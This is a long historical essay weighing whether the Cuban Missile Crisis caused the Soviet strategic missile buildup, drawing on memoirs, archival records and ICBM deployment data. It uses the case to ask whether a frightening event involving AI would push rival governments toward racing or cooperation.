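# The Soviet strategic buildup after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and what it suggests about shocks and cooperation

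## The missile balance in 1962 and how the crisis ended

The Cuban Missile Crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962. An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile bases under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy put a naval blockade around the island and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed. Most historians regard the crisis as the closest the world has come to nuclear war.

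In 1962 the Soviet Union had a few dozen missiles able to reach the United States from Soviet soil. Ten years later it had about 1,500 on land and more than 500 on submarines, according to an American intelligence count published online by The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents. People often attribute this buildup to the crisis, saying that Soviet leaders backed down because they were weaker and swore never to be in that position again. If that is right, it also matters for AI. Some people expect that a frightening event involving AI would lead rival governments to cooperate, but after the missile crisis one of the rivals armed itself as fast as it could.

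### The weapons

An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, is a land-based rocket with a range above 5,500 km, enough to carry a nuclear warhead from one superpower to the other in about half an hour. A submarine-launched ballistic missile, or SLBM, can also carry a nuclear warhead, but its launch vessel can hide underwater. Together with long-range bombers, these missiles make up a country's strategic forces, the nuclear weapons that can strike its rival's homeland. Medium- and intermediate-range missiles fly a few thousand kilometres at most. From Soviet territory they could hit Paris or Tokyo but not Chicago, so they did not count as strategic unless they were based closer to the United States.

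A missile's protection matters as much as its range. The first ICBMs were called soft because they stood on open pads, where crews spent hours fuelling them and a bomb would have wrecked them even from a good distance. A hardened silo is an underground concrete launcher built to survive a nearby nuclear explosion. If a government has only a few soft missiles and its enemy knows where they are, it has to worry about losing them before it can fire them.

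Parity means rough equality in strategic forces. Whether two sides have reached it depends on the measure used, which can be the number of launchers (the pads, silos and submarine tubes from which missiles are fired), the number of warheads, or the damage each side could do.

### The missile gap and its exposure

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. In October 1957 it had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a version of its first ICBM, the R-7, and Khrushchev later boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American intelligence agencies could photograph only part of the country. For the rest they relied on guesses about what Soviet industry could build, and these varied widely. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the agency had forecast in 1960 that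 the Soviet Union would have 150 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy forecast 50 and the Air Force 200. For mid-1963 the forecasts ran from 200 to 700. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" a theme of his presidential campaign.

The supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles did not exist. Roswell Gilpatric became deputy secretary of defense in January 1961. In an interview kept by WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, he recalled that he and his superior, Robert McNamara, had concluded by February or March that the United States was ahead. That September, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Air Force intelligence dissented, estimating about 50.

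The agencies thought the number was so low because the R-7, though powerful, was cumbersome, and Soviet leaders had probably decided around 1958 to build only a few while their engineers worked on a better missile. The analysts believed that Soviet leaders still wanted several hundred ICBM launchers as soon as practical, and they expected 75 to 125 by mid-1963. They wrote this thirteen months before the crisis, which is evidence that the crisis did not cause all of the later growth.

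The administration announced the true balance on 21 October 1961, in a speech that Gilpatric gave to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long excerpts and reported that Kennedy and the State Department had approved the text. Gilpatric spoke of 600 heavy bombers, many more medium bombers that could reach the Soviet Union by refuelling in the air, and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles of all kinds. His central claim was that even after a surprise attack, the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could hit in a first strike.

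The speech was prompted by the dispute over Berlin, where Khrushchev had been using the threat of his supposed missile lead to press the Western powers to give up their position. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), Gilpatric connected the speech with both Berlin and discussions then under way among the NATO allies. The speech was also alarming for Moscow because, as Kahan and Long (1972) point out in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, an early study of the strategic background, the Americans had shown they could locate the Soviet missiles as well as count them, and the missiles were not hardened against attack. Rodion Malinovsky, the Soviet defence minister, accused Washington of preparing a surprise nuclear attack.

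The United States was meanwhile building faster. Kennedy had asked for the money in his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (March 1961). He wanted 29 Polaris submarines instead of the planned 19, each carrying 16 missiles, and he wanted the yards to deliver twelve a year instead of five. He also asked Congress to double the production capacity for Minuteman, a new solid-fuel ICBM that needed no fuelling before launch and sat in a hardened silo. Kennedy called the spare capacity insurance against an uncertain future. The timing is odd, since Gilpatric recalled that he and McNamara had by then found that the Soviet Union had no lead. The administration did not trim the program after the September estimate either. In a later speech, which Kahan and Long cite, McNamara explained that the program was a hedge because the Soviet Union had the factories to build a large ICBM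 force if it chose.

Soviet leaders therefore saw a rival that was well ahead and speeding up. They also heard Kennedy remark early in 1962 that in some circumstances the United States must be ready to use nuclear weapons first. In June, McNamara set out a doctrine of aiming at military targets and sparing cities. This could seem humane in Washington, but it alarmed Moscow because the military targets included Soviet missiles, and targeting missiles is of little use unless they are hit before launch.

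### The forces of October 1962

In *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, Norris (2012) set out to list every nuclear weapon that either side could have used in October and November 1962. His count is the fullest, and the table gives his figures.

| What is counted | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads of every kind in the stockpile | about 26,400 | about 3,300 |
| Weapons that could be used against the other's homeland | about 3,500 | about 300 |
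| ICBMs ready to fire | 182 (the peak, on 3 November) | 42 |
| SLBMs on alert | 112 | none |
| Bombers | 1,479 | about 160 |

The American lead was eight to one, twelve to one or a little over four to one, depending on the row. The second row is the relevant one for a war between the two countries, and even twelve to one probably overstates Soviet strength. All but about 40 of the 300 Soviet weapons were bombs that slow aircraft would have had to carry over the Arctic, past American and Canadian fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles. Anatoly Gribkov, a Soviet general who helped plan the Cuban operation, said Khrushchev and his advisers had a ratio of about 17 to 1 in mind. Norris thinks this is a little high, but it may be better evidence of how the balance looked from the Kremlin than the corrected figure.

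Some of the table's entries are less certain than they look. It lists "none" for Soviet SLBMs because the missiles flew only a few hundred kilometres, the submarines had to surface to fire, and none played a part in the crisis. The Soviet navy did have dozens of missile submarines, and a comparison that Norris reprints lists 97 launchers on them. The figure of 42 ICBMs comes from a historian of the Soviet missile forces. Bernstein (2012), in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, gives a range of 20 to 44 and adds that American officials at the time believed the number was about 75. It is also unclear how many of the ICBMs were in protected sites. Norris puts 26 of the 36 newer Soviet ICBMs, the R-16s, in silos, which is hard to reconcile with an American estimate, also in his paper, of 32 launchers at unprotected sites that June.

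On any of these numbers, the United States had what Bernstein calls a near-counterforce capability, meaning that it might have destroyed most of the Soviet ICBMs on the ground by striking first. That was not enough for Kennedy. Kahan and Long stress that nobody could promise him a strike would destroy every missile, that a Soviet first strike could have killed tens of millions of Americans, and that more than 550 shorter-range Soviet missiles threatened Western Europe. The Soviet Union could therefore do the United States terrible harm, but it was inferior in that it stood to lose far more than its opponent in a confrontation that might end in war. Both governments knew this, and Soviet leaders had reason to expect that they would be the ones to give way.

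### Why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba

The straightforward remedy was to build more ICBMs, but this was a poor option in 1962. According to Kahan and Long, the Americans had a long lead, the Soviet ICBMs then available were large, vulnerable to attack and slow to launch, and a crash program would have used money that Khrushchev wanted for other things while adding little to Soviet security.

Soviet factories already made shorter-range missiles in quantity. The R-12 could fly about 2,080 km and the R-14 about 4,500 km, so basing them in Cuba, 90 miles from Florida, would make them strategic weapons. According to Norris's reconstruction, the plan was for 24 R-12 launchers and 16 R-14 launchers, with two missiles per launcher. Those 40 launchers would have nearly doubled the number of missiles the Soviet Union could fire at the United States in a first salvo. Deploying them would have taken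 months, while building a new ICBM force would have taken years. From Cuba, the R-12s could reach 38 per cent of the bases of the B-52, the main American heavy bomber, and the R-14s could reach all of them. The missiles would have been unprotected and easy to hit, but they would still have complicated any American plan for a disarming strike, and Khrushchev needed them only until something better was ready.

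In 1972, before the American files on Cuba had opened, Kahan and Long took this to be the main motive and said that most other analysts agreed. In April 1961 the United States had landed Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. After that failed, it ran Operation Mongoose, a secret campaign of sabotage and assassination plots. In an essay for the Cold War International History Project (2024), Thomas Blanton describes a July 1962 planning paper, on the stationery of the defense secretary's office, that listed the option of finding a provocation and removing Castro by force. When these papers came out in 1989, McNamara said that if he had been Cuban, he might have expected an invasion himself. Blanton thinks the papers support the Soviet and Cuban claim that the main motive was to defend Cuba.

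The shipments suggest that both motives were real. Besides the big missiles, the Soviet Union sent 80 cruise missiles with a range of 50 to 60 miles and a dozen nuclear rockets with a shorter range. These could not have reached Florida, and their obvious use was against a landing force. A few R-12s might also have been enough to make an American president hesitate to invade. The sixteen launchers for a missile that could reach every B-52 base in the United States are harder to explain as a defence of Cuba.

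Accounts of the deployment often include two further motives. Khrushchev may have hoped to try again in Berlin from a stronger position, though Bernstein considers the evidence for this inadequate. Khrushchev also claimed, years later, that he had been responding to the 15 American Jupiter missiles in Turkey, the last of which had become operational only in March 1962. Bernstein finds that plausible.

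If the nuclear balance was a major motive for sending missiles to Cuba, Soviet leaders were already trying to escape from inferiority in the spring of 1962, and the crisis closed off one way of doing it. It is more likely that they learned something new from the crisis if their motive was almost entirely Cuba's safety.

### The settlement

Kennedy saw photographs of the Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 16 October. On the 22nd he announced a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine", and the American military raised its alert. By then 42 R-12 missiles had reached Cuba, six of them for training, along with warheads for the other 36. The R-14s were still at sea and turned back. On the evening of 27 October Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He said that the United States would remove the bases itself unless the Soviets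 committed by the next day to removing them. In return, he offered a pledge not to invade Cuba and a private assurance that American Jupiter missiles would be withdrawn from Turkey. Khrushchev accepted the following morning.

The Soviet Union publicly agreed to withdraw its missiles from Cuba under United Nations inspection, in return for an American pledge not to invade the island. Kennedy also secretly promised to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Only about half of his senior advisers knew of that promise, Bernstein reports, and it stayed secret for about 25 years. Khrushchev tried to confirm it by letter, but according to the Cold War International History Project, Robert Kennedy handed the letter back to Dobrynin on 30 October and explained that such a document could ruin his political career if it surfaced. The United States took down the last Jupiter in Turkey in April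 1963.

The public part of the deal took weeks to carry out. Castro, whom nobody had consulted, refused to let inspectors into Cuba. By agreement, Soviet crews instead uncovered the missiles on the decks of the departing ships, and American ships and aircraft counted them at sea. The United States also insisted that the 42 Il-28 bombers sent to Cuba were offensive weapons and had to leave. Khrushchev agreed to remove them on 20 November, and Kennedy lifted the blockade that day. The American pledge not to invade was conditional on United Nations inspection, which never took place, so it remained a conditional statement of intent.

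Only a small circle in each capital knew that the United States had also agreed to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Everyone else saw the Soviet Union ship nuclear missiles to Cuba and then take them home as the American navy watched, in exchange for a promise not to invade the island, which the United States denied planning to do. Khrushchev could not mention the agreement on Turkey, which would have made the outcome look like a bargain.

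### The argument in five steps

Kahan and Long drew the moral that many others have drawn since. The crisis confirmed for Soviet leaders that nuclear superiority let the United States coerce them, and they came away wanting parity more than before. ("More than before" is a modest claim. Retellings tend to drop the qualification.) Carried over to AI, the reasoning has five steps:

1. After October 1962 Soviet leaders resolved never again to face the United States from a position of strategic inferiority.
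2. Their missile and naval programs then sped up.
3. The crisis was the cause.
4. Its overall result was more racing than restraint, even allowing for the arms control agreements of 1963.
5. An AI shock, meaning a sudden event that changes what governments believe about the danger of AI or about their own standing in it, would work on rival states in the same way.

Each of these steps can fail separately. Leaders can make a vow in anger and not change the budget. Production can rise steeply after a crisis because designers have finished a missile ordered years earlier, and in 1961 American analysts were already expecting roughly that kind of growth. The crisis could have caused the buildup and also frightened both governments into agreements they would not otherwise have signed, in which case we have to weigh one effect against the other. All four historical steps could be true and the fifth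 still false, because one side visibly lost the Cuban crisis, while an accident with an AI system might have no winner for the loser to catch up with.

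## Whether Soviet leaders resolved never to be caught weaker again

A resolve is a decision that binds later choices. If Soviet leaders made one after October 1962, they would have kept paying for missiles even when they badly wanted the money for other things, and they would have treated the matter as closed when a colleague objected. People can also sound as if they made a resolve when they didn't. A humiliated official may swear in anger that it will never happen again, and a negotiator may say the same to stop the other side from pressing too hard. After the missiles are deployed, the officials responsible may sincerely say they did it because of Cuba, even if they had made no such resolve.

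Almost all the evidence that Soviet leaders resolved never to be caught weaker again comes from what people remembered hearing. The best-known example is a remark a Soviet diplomat made to an American lawyer.

### Kuznetsov's remark to McCloy

When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, he sent Vasily Kuznetsov, the first deputy foreign minister, to New York to work out the details. Kuznetsov negotiated with Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, and John McCloy, a lawyer who was coordinating Kennedy's work on disarmament. At some point he told McCloy that the Soviet Union would not go through this again, though accounts differ on his exact words.

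An early written version of Kuznetsov's remark dates from October 1970, when American officials thought they had just stopped the Soviet Union from building a naval base at Cienfuegos, in Cuba. In *Memorandum From Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council Staff*, Sonnenfeldt warned his superior, Henry Kissinger, to expect large new Soviet military spending as a result. He gave the remark in brackets as "This will never happen again", with no source or explanation, so he probably assumed Kissinger knew the story. He used it to support a theory about Kremlin intrigue that he called fanciful.

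Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, published a sharper version in his 1973 memoirs: "You Americans will never be able to do this to us again." He wrote that the galling decision to withdraw had accelerated Soviet missile construction. Bohlen had left Washington early in the crisis to become ambassador in Paris and took no part in the New York talks, so he too got the remark secondhand.

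McCloy told the story himself in August 1979, in Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearings printed as *The SALT II Treaty* (1979). He said Kuznetsov suspected that McCloy's house was bugged and made him sit outside on the fence while they discussed how the missiles would leave Cuba. When they had finished, they shook hands, and Kuznetsov said his government would live up to its commitment, "but we are never going to be in this position again". McCloy added that the senators could probably trace the start of the buildup to around that time.

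This is the only first-hand version of the three, and it is the mildest. It also begins with a promise to comply, which the others leave out and which makes Kuznetsov sound as if he is accepting unwelcome terms while trying to keep some dignity. None of the three versions mentions weapons, although Bohlen's wording is about taking a capability away from the Americans, which does suggest missiles. McCloy's wording is much more open. "This position" could mean strategic inferiority, but it could also mean being caught with missiles on an island that the Soviet navy could not defend. On the second reading, the Soviet government could keep its word simply by never sending missiles overseas again.

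McCloy was 84 when he testified, and he was recalling a conversation from nearly seventeen years earlier. He wanted the senators to repair what he saw as a dangerous weakness in America's land-based missiles, and his case was stronger if the Soviet Union had vowed to arm and then done so. In the same testimony he said he had visited Khrushchev on the Black Sea a few weeks before Khrushchev met Kennedy, but the visit came about seven weeks after that meeting. McCloy (1985), in *John Jay McCloy, 1985 March*, an interview about another statesman, warned that memory "plays tricks if you don't watch out". His account of Kuznetsov also runs on into talk of Middle Eastern oil and warm-water ports, and it is hard to tell from the transcript which of these views were Kuznetsov's and which were Kissinger's.

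This doesn't mean that he made it up. Sonnenfeldt's memorandum shows that the story was going around Washington nine years before the hearing, and a short, defiant remark is easier to remember than the order of two summer meetings. But the exact wording, which is what people usually quote, is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

The records of the talks do not settle the matter. Kuznetsov and Valerian Zorin, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, sent Moscow a long account of a meeting with Stevenson and McCloy on 5 November (*Telegram from Soviet envoys in New York V.V. Kuznetsov and V.A. Zorin*, 1962). The State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* describes the same meeting. Both telegrams mention a conversation between McCloy and Kuznetsov the day before. The Soviet one places it at McCloy's country house, so it is the most likely occasion for the talk on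 the fence. Neither telegram includes the remark, but both report on the next day's meeting, so its absence proves little.

The date of Kuznetsov's remark is uncertain by a couple of weeks, and it is not clear whether he was talking about the missiles, the Il-28 bombers or the whole affair. McCloy remembered a handshake on a finished deal, but there was no finished deal on 4 November. Kuznetsov spent part of that day's talk objecting to the American demand to remove the bombers. On the 5th the two sides argued about the bombers for more than half of a meeting that lasted over three hours, and Stevenson spoke of "a very serious impasse". *The Missiles of October*, Peter Rodman's *Commentary* essay from twenty years after the crisis, places the remark in the negotiations over the bombers, which went on until 20 November.

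It is also unclear whether Kuznetsov was speaking for Moscow or for himself. At the meeting on 5 November he often read from a prepared text. If Moscow had told him to make the remark as well, it was a message for Kennedy, perhaps meant to discourage further demands. Otherwise, he was saying how he felt. Either way, he was not reporting a decision about missiles, and he was not well placed to do so. The party leadership, the defence ministry and the ministries that ran the arms factories settled weapons programs among themselves. Kuznetsov was a diplomat who had been in New York since the end of October, so he would have missed any discussion in Moscow of what to do next.

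If the remark was a warning, it made little impression. McCloy telephoned Kennedy after the talk at the country house and, according to Kuznetsov and Zorin, reported back that the president was pleased with the results. Kennedy's crisis committee also discussed the New York talks on 5 November. Its record of that day's business, listed among further documents in the State Department's *November 1962*, is a single page. As late as April 1965, McNamara told an American magazine that Soviet leaders had decided they had lost the race in numbers and were not trying to build a force as large as America's. Kuznetsov's sentence looked like a prophecy only when the missiles began to appear in large numbers. By 1982 Rodman was calling it "famous" and using it to sum up how the Soviet Union had understood the crisis, though a single remark is weak evidence for so broad a conclusion.

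### What Soviet witnesses remembered

Kuznetsov also appears in the memoirs of Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who became an under-secretary-general of the United Nations and defected to the United States in 1978. In an extract that Time published in 1985 as *Breaking with Moscow*, Shevchenko recalled hearing the usually calm Kuznetsov declare with emotion that the country would "never tolerate such humiliation as we suffered in the missile crisis".

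If Shevchenko's memory was accurate, his account is in one way better evidence than McCloy's. Kuznetsov was speaking to a Soviet colleague, not trying to impress an American negotiator, so he would have meant what he said in New York. But Shevchenko gives no date or occasion. His book came out after Bohlen and McCloy had both made the remark public. He had defected to the United States and was writing for American readers, many of whom already believed that the Soviet Union had armed because of Cuba. He may have remembered the scene more clearly because he had read about a similar one.

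More usefully, he also wrote that after the crisis the Soviet Union opted for both numbers and quality in strategic weapons, and that in later years, whenever anyone opposed this, somebody would be sure to say, "Remember Cuba?" This is close to what we would expect if leaders had made a binding decision, with an official objecting to the cost and a colleague ending the discussion by mentioning the crisis. But it also means that officials kept objecting, so the matter was less settled than a vow would suggest. People also often use an argument because it works, whatever their own reasons are, so a general who had wanted more missiles since 1959 would have had good reason to mention Cuba.

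Shevchenko thought that the generals had indeed wanted them all along. He rejected the idea, common in the West, that the military had talked Khrushchev into the Cuban deployment. In his account Khrushchev imposed it on them. They had no interest in a quick fix with shorter-range missiles and wanted long, solid programs that would bring parity with the United States and later superiority. This was safe but enormously expensive, and Khrushchev had promised to overtake American production by 1970 and did not want to give up on the Soviet consumer. After the crisis the military's arguments prevailed and Khrushchev "had to forget butter". (His spending decisions of 1963 are a better test of this than Shevchenko's phrase.)

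In Shevchenko's account, the officers already had their program before the crisis, which weakened Khrushchev, who had been refusing to pay for all of it. This is more plausible than the story that Soviet leaders vowed never to be caught weaker again, and it still gives the crisis an important part. But Shevchenko's position limits how far he can vouch for it. He was a Foreign Ministry official who joined the Soviet mission in New York in the summer of 1963. He could report what he heard informally, but diplomats of his rank did not attend the meetings where the leadership approved missiles.

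Gribkov, a general who helped plan the deployment, was closer to the military side and wrote about the crisis after the Soviet Union had collapsed. He recalled that Soviet officers found it humiliating when the Americans inspected the ships carrying the missiles home. His account is good evidence of how officers felt, but only about the inspections. Gribkov also argued that forty missiles in Cuba would not have changed the strategic balance very much. If he was right, withdrawing the missiles left the Soviet Union not much weaker than keeping them there would have, and the humiliation came from how they were withdrawn.

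Andrei Kokoshin (2012) quotes Gribkov's recollection in *Reflections on the Cuban Missile Crisis in the Context of Strategic Stability* and adds the closest thing there is to testimony about an actual vow. Kokoshin, who held senior defence posts in Russia in the 1990s and was later secretary of its Security Council, wrote that he had heard high-ranking Soviet officers reminisce about a promise, made after the crisis, never to let it happen again. He believed that what he called a "syndrome" left by the crisis led to the decision to expand the intercontinental forces rapidly.

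Kokoshin's report does more than repeat the Kuznetsov story, because he knew the right people and the officers were reminiscing with a colleague, not warning an American. However, he does not name the officers, say when he heard them, or say who made the promise to whom. It could have been a formal undertaking by the defence minister to the party leadership, or informal talk among colonels. Kokoshin could not have known at first hand, since he was still living with his parents in October 1962. The officers also had a stake in the story. They had spent their careers in forces that the buildup made large and well funded, and it is more satisfying to remember that as keeping a promise than as winning a competition for money.

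A promise among officers also could not bind the Soviet Union unless the people who controlled the money agreed. The General Staff often had less influence over how many missiles to build than the defence industries and their patrons in the party.

Kokoshin also mentions a practical reason for arming. After the withdrawal, the Soviet Union had nowhere to base shorter-range missiles within reach of the American mainland, so any missile aimed at the United States would have to be intercontinental. Soviet planners could have worked this out in November 1962 without feeling humiliated or resolving never to be weaker again.

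There are fewer independent witnesses than there seem to be. Sonnenfeldt, Bohlen, McCloy and Rodman all report the same remark by Kuznetsov, and one of Shevchenko's two stories is also about him. The remaining evidence is Shevchenko's "Remember Cuba?" story, Gribkov's account of the ships, and the unnamed officers whom Kokoshin overheard. These accounts agree, and they come from different parts of the Soviet government. But all of them appeared in print after the buildup had become obvious, when anyone looking back would naturally connect it with the crisis.

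### How Khrushchev read the outcome

Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union until October 1964, defended the settlement to the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament, on 12 December 1962 as a success for the cause of peace. Chinese leaders, who called imperialism a "paper tiger", were accusing him of cowardice. He answered that people who said so knew that this tiger had "atomic teeth". Rodman, writing in Commentary, takes this remark as a sign of how strongly the crisis had impressed on Khrushchev the importance of nuclear weapons, and moves straight on to the rearmament that followed. This stretches the evidence, because Khrushchev was explaining why he had compromised and was citing American nuclear weapons as his reason for caution. He could have used the same words to defend a policy of avoiding confrontations altogether.

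Khrushchev was blunter in private. Some months after the crisis, the American magazine editor Norman Cousins came to see him to negotiate the release of two imprisoned cardinals. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Cousins, 1977) recounts what Khrushchev told him about Cuba. Khrushchev said he had asked his military advisers whether they could assure him that holding firm would not kill 500 million people. He said they looked at him as if he were mad or a traitor, and worried most that the Chinese or the Albanians would accuse the Soviet Union of weakness. "To hell with these maniacs," he had thought, and he decided to remove the missiles if the Americans would promise to leave Cuba's government alone. He asked Cousins what good it would have done him, in the last hour of his life, to know that the country was in ruins but its national honour was intact.

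This hardly suggests a leader who had sworn to avenge a humiliation. Khrushchev did have reasons to put it this way to Cousins, a well-known campaigner against nuclear testing who could be expected to repeat the conversation in Washington. It suited Khrushchev to appear saner than his generals. Cousins's article also came out fourteen years later. Even so, if Khrushchev had wanted Americans to believe that the Soviet Union would never accept inferiority again, as Kuznetsov apparently did, this was a good opportunity to say so, and in Cousins's account he did not.

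The conversation also supports Gribkov. As Khrushchev described them, his advisers worried a great deal about looking weak to China and Albania. More ICBMs would not obviously have helped with that.

In his memoirs, dictated in retirement after his colleagues had removed him, Khrushchev called the outcome of the crisis a triumph. But in the second volume, as Rodman notes, he also said that Cuba had brought home to him the importance of building long-range missiles. In *Cuban Missile Crisis*, Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the crisis in the State Department and later became one of its leading historians, advised caution about the memoirs as a whole. Khrushchev was speaking from memory, without his papers, and he told the story as he wanted people to remember it. Because his colleagues had thought him reckless, he would have wanted to show both that he had won in Cuba and that he had looked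 after the country's defences.

Still, the two statements are compatible. Khrushchev may well have believed that he had saved Castro and avoided a war, and also that future missiles should be based on Soviet soil with enough range to reach the United States. Deploying missiles in Cuba, the cheaper way to reduce Soviet inferiority, was no longer possible, which left building long-range ones. A leader can draw that conclusion without feeling disgraced. It is a practical lesson about how to deploy missiles, and it leaves open how many he would buy and how fast, which a real resolve would have partly settled.

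### The Soviet records

If Soviet leaders made such a decision, it should have left a written record, and historians have looked for one. They had little evidence at first. When Mikhail Gorbachev reportedly asked for a briefing on the crisis in the late 1980s, the Soviet archives on it turned out to be incomplete. Garthoff thought this was one reason surviving Soviet participants had begun to talk. Their recollections filled gaps in the written record.

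The Russian Foreign Ministry later opened part of its files. The first release consisted of 21 documents, as the Cold War International History Project reported, and only one was a message from Kuznetsov alone. According to the introduction to *Russian Foreign Ministry Documents*, the release was about a fifth of a 734-page file, and many other papers remained classified at the time. Further releases followed, and the project has published cables in which Kuznetsov and Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's envoy to Havana, reported on their talks with McCloy and Stevenson. These cables are valuable for studying the diplomacy of the settlement, but they are unlikely to record a decision about missile production, since the people who wrote them had no part in making one.

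The natural place to look for such a resolution is the records of the Presidium, the small committee, chaired by Khrushchev, that led the Communist Party. Vladimir Malin, a party official, took notes at its meetings. The Cold War International History Project has published translations of his notes on the crisis and of Khrushchev's account of it to the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný on 30 October, two days after the settlement. Malin's notes are brief, sometimes only a few words for each speaker, and none of the people who report a vow cites them in support. This is only slight evidence against a formal resolution by the whole Presidium, because much of the discussion of weapons took place elsewhere, in the Defence Council, the defence ministry and the General Staff. Any record of a minister promising the leadership in November 1962 that the country would never be so weak again is probably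 in those bodies' files, most of which are still closed to historians.

For now, the testimony is stronger for some Soviet leaders than for others. It is fairly convincing that senior officers felt humiliated and afterwards used Cuba to argue for parity, which they had already wanted. Kuznetsov very probably told McCloy something like "never again" and meant it, but he had no authority to commit anyone else. Khrushchev still wanted long-range missiles after the crisis, as he had before it, and there is no good evidence that he made such a vow.

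The largest gap in the testimony concerns Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, who replaced Khrushchev and governed for most of the decade in which the buildup took place. Any lasting resolve would have had to be theirs, but none of these witnesses quotes either man on the subject. The closest testimony is Shevchenko's remark about how officials argued in later years, which doesn't identify any particular official. What Brezhnev and Kosygin decided, and whether they decided it because of Cuba, has to be inferred from which missiles the Soviet government ordered and when.

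## Soviet land-based missiles: what was ordered before the crisis and what after

The Soviet ICBM force grew much faster after the crisis than before it. But a missile takes years to develop and its silo takes many months to build, so some of the missiles deployed in the late 1960s were already being designed when Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba.

Soviet leaders could have sped up the buildup after Cuba by starting new missile programs, hurrying those under way, or deploying more of the missiles already developed, and they could have done any one of these without the others. The evidence of a new program is a decree, the joint order of the party leadership and the government that started work on a Soviet weapon. A hurried program should have a short lead time, the interval between that decree and the missile's entry into service. Larger deployments show in the number of launchers, after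 a delay for construction.

Most of the decree and test dates below come from Russian missile histories, and most of the launcher counts come from American intelligence. Each missile has a Soviet name, such as R-16, and a Western code, such as SS-7.

### Missiles from before the crisis

The R-7, which had launched Sputnik, used liquid oxygen. Because liquid oxygen boils away, crews had to fuel the missile shortly before launch. Soviet missiles were developed by design bureaus, state engineering firms that competed for weapons orders. On 3 May 1959 the government told Mikhail Yangel's bureau in Dnepropetrovsk, Ukraine, to develop the R-16 (SS-7), whose propellants would stay liquid at ordinary temperatures.

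The clearest case of haste in these programs is the R-16, which was rushed more than two years before the Cuban crisis. According to *R-16 strategic missile system with 8K64 missile*, an entry on the Russian reference site Missilery.info, a government decree cited a worsening international situation and demanded flight tests by the end of 1960 and mass production in 1962. Yangel's engineers saved time by borrowing from the R-12 and R-14, the shorter-range missiles that later figured in the Cuban plan. When the first ground firing of the R-16's first stage wrecked part of the test stand, officials skipped the remaining firings of that stage. On 24 October 1960, a fault ignited the second stage on the launch pad while people were still working around the missile. The explosion killed 74 people by Missilery.info's count, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces.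 The Space Review's *Unleashing hell* gives a range of 60 to 150 deaths. The R-16 nevertheless flew on 2 February 1961, and the first three regiments were ready for duty on 1 November, thirty months after the decree.

The push for missiles continued after the explosion. Irina Bystrova (2023), in a review of a Russian collection of documents on the missile forces, describes a note that the defence minister, Malinovsky, sent to Brezhnev and others in January 1961. He wanted the government to cut back scientific space research so that the leading design bureaus could push ahead with strategic missiles and other military work. Missiles' share of the defence ministry's orders rose from 8.5 per cent in 1958 to 43.8 per cent in 1961.

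The R-16 was still a poor weapon for a country that feared a first strike. Its oxidiser, a form of nitric acid, corroded seals and valves, so crews normally stored the missile empty. Once fuelled, it could stand for 30 days according to Missilery.info, or for only a few days according to The Space Review. Yangel's bureau started work on a silo version in May 1960 and launched one from a silo in January 1962. The first regiment with silos went on alert on 5 February 1963, about three months after the crisis, which was too soon for the crisis to have prompted the work. Each group of three silos shared a fuel store, so the silos stood in a row about 100 metres apart, and one American warhead could have destroyed all three.

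Kahan and Long say that Khrushchev deployed the R-16 faster after Cuba. Launcher counts partly support this. In *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1990), Robert Norris and Thomas Cochran count 26 R-16 launchers at the end of 1962, 64 a year later, 153 at the end of 1964 and 186 in 1965. (Other counts put the peak at 197 or 202.) But the government had scheduled mass production for 1962 long before the crisis, and the total of 80 ICBM launchers at the end of 1963 was at the low end of a 1961 American forecast of 75 to 125 by mid-1963. Growth in 1963 was therefore no faster than expected before anyone thought of putting missiles in Cuba. The crisis is more likely to have affected the 89 R-16 launchers added in 1964, since the government could have ordered some of them in the winter after it.

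The R-9 (SS-8) came from Sergei Korolev's bureau and, like the bureau's earlier R-7, used liquid oxygen. Korolev's engineers started it in 1959 and first flew it in April 1961. Norris and Cochran, in a 1997 edition of their tables, date its deployment from November 1963 and its peak to 1965, with 14 launchers on open sites and 9 in silos. The R-9 was ready within about a year of the crisis, but the government bought enough for only 23 launchers. If Soviet leaders had simply wanted as many ICBMs as possible as soon as possible, they would probably have bought more.

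The Soviets also cancelled a missile they had ordered before the crisis, the UR-200. Its designer, Vladimir Chelomey, had offered it to Khrushchev at the start of the 1960s as part of a family of "versatile rockets" (UR in Russian), and promoted it as both an ICBM and a launcher for satellites and anti-satellite weapons. RussianSpaceWeb, a site on Soviet rocketry by the journalist Anatoly Zak, dates the decrees for it to March and August 1961. The first launch, on 5 November 1963, failed, and so did the second. In September 1964 Khrushchev went to the Baikonur test range to see the UR-200 and a competing missile from Yangel's bureau, the R-36, and afterwards he chose the R-36. His son Sergei, who worked for Chelomey, wrote decades later that he still did not know why, because the two had seemed almost identical to him. A history published by the factory that made the UR-200 suggests it was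 rejected because it could not stay fuelled for long.

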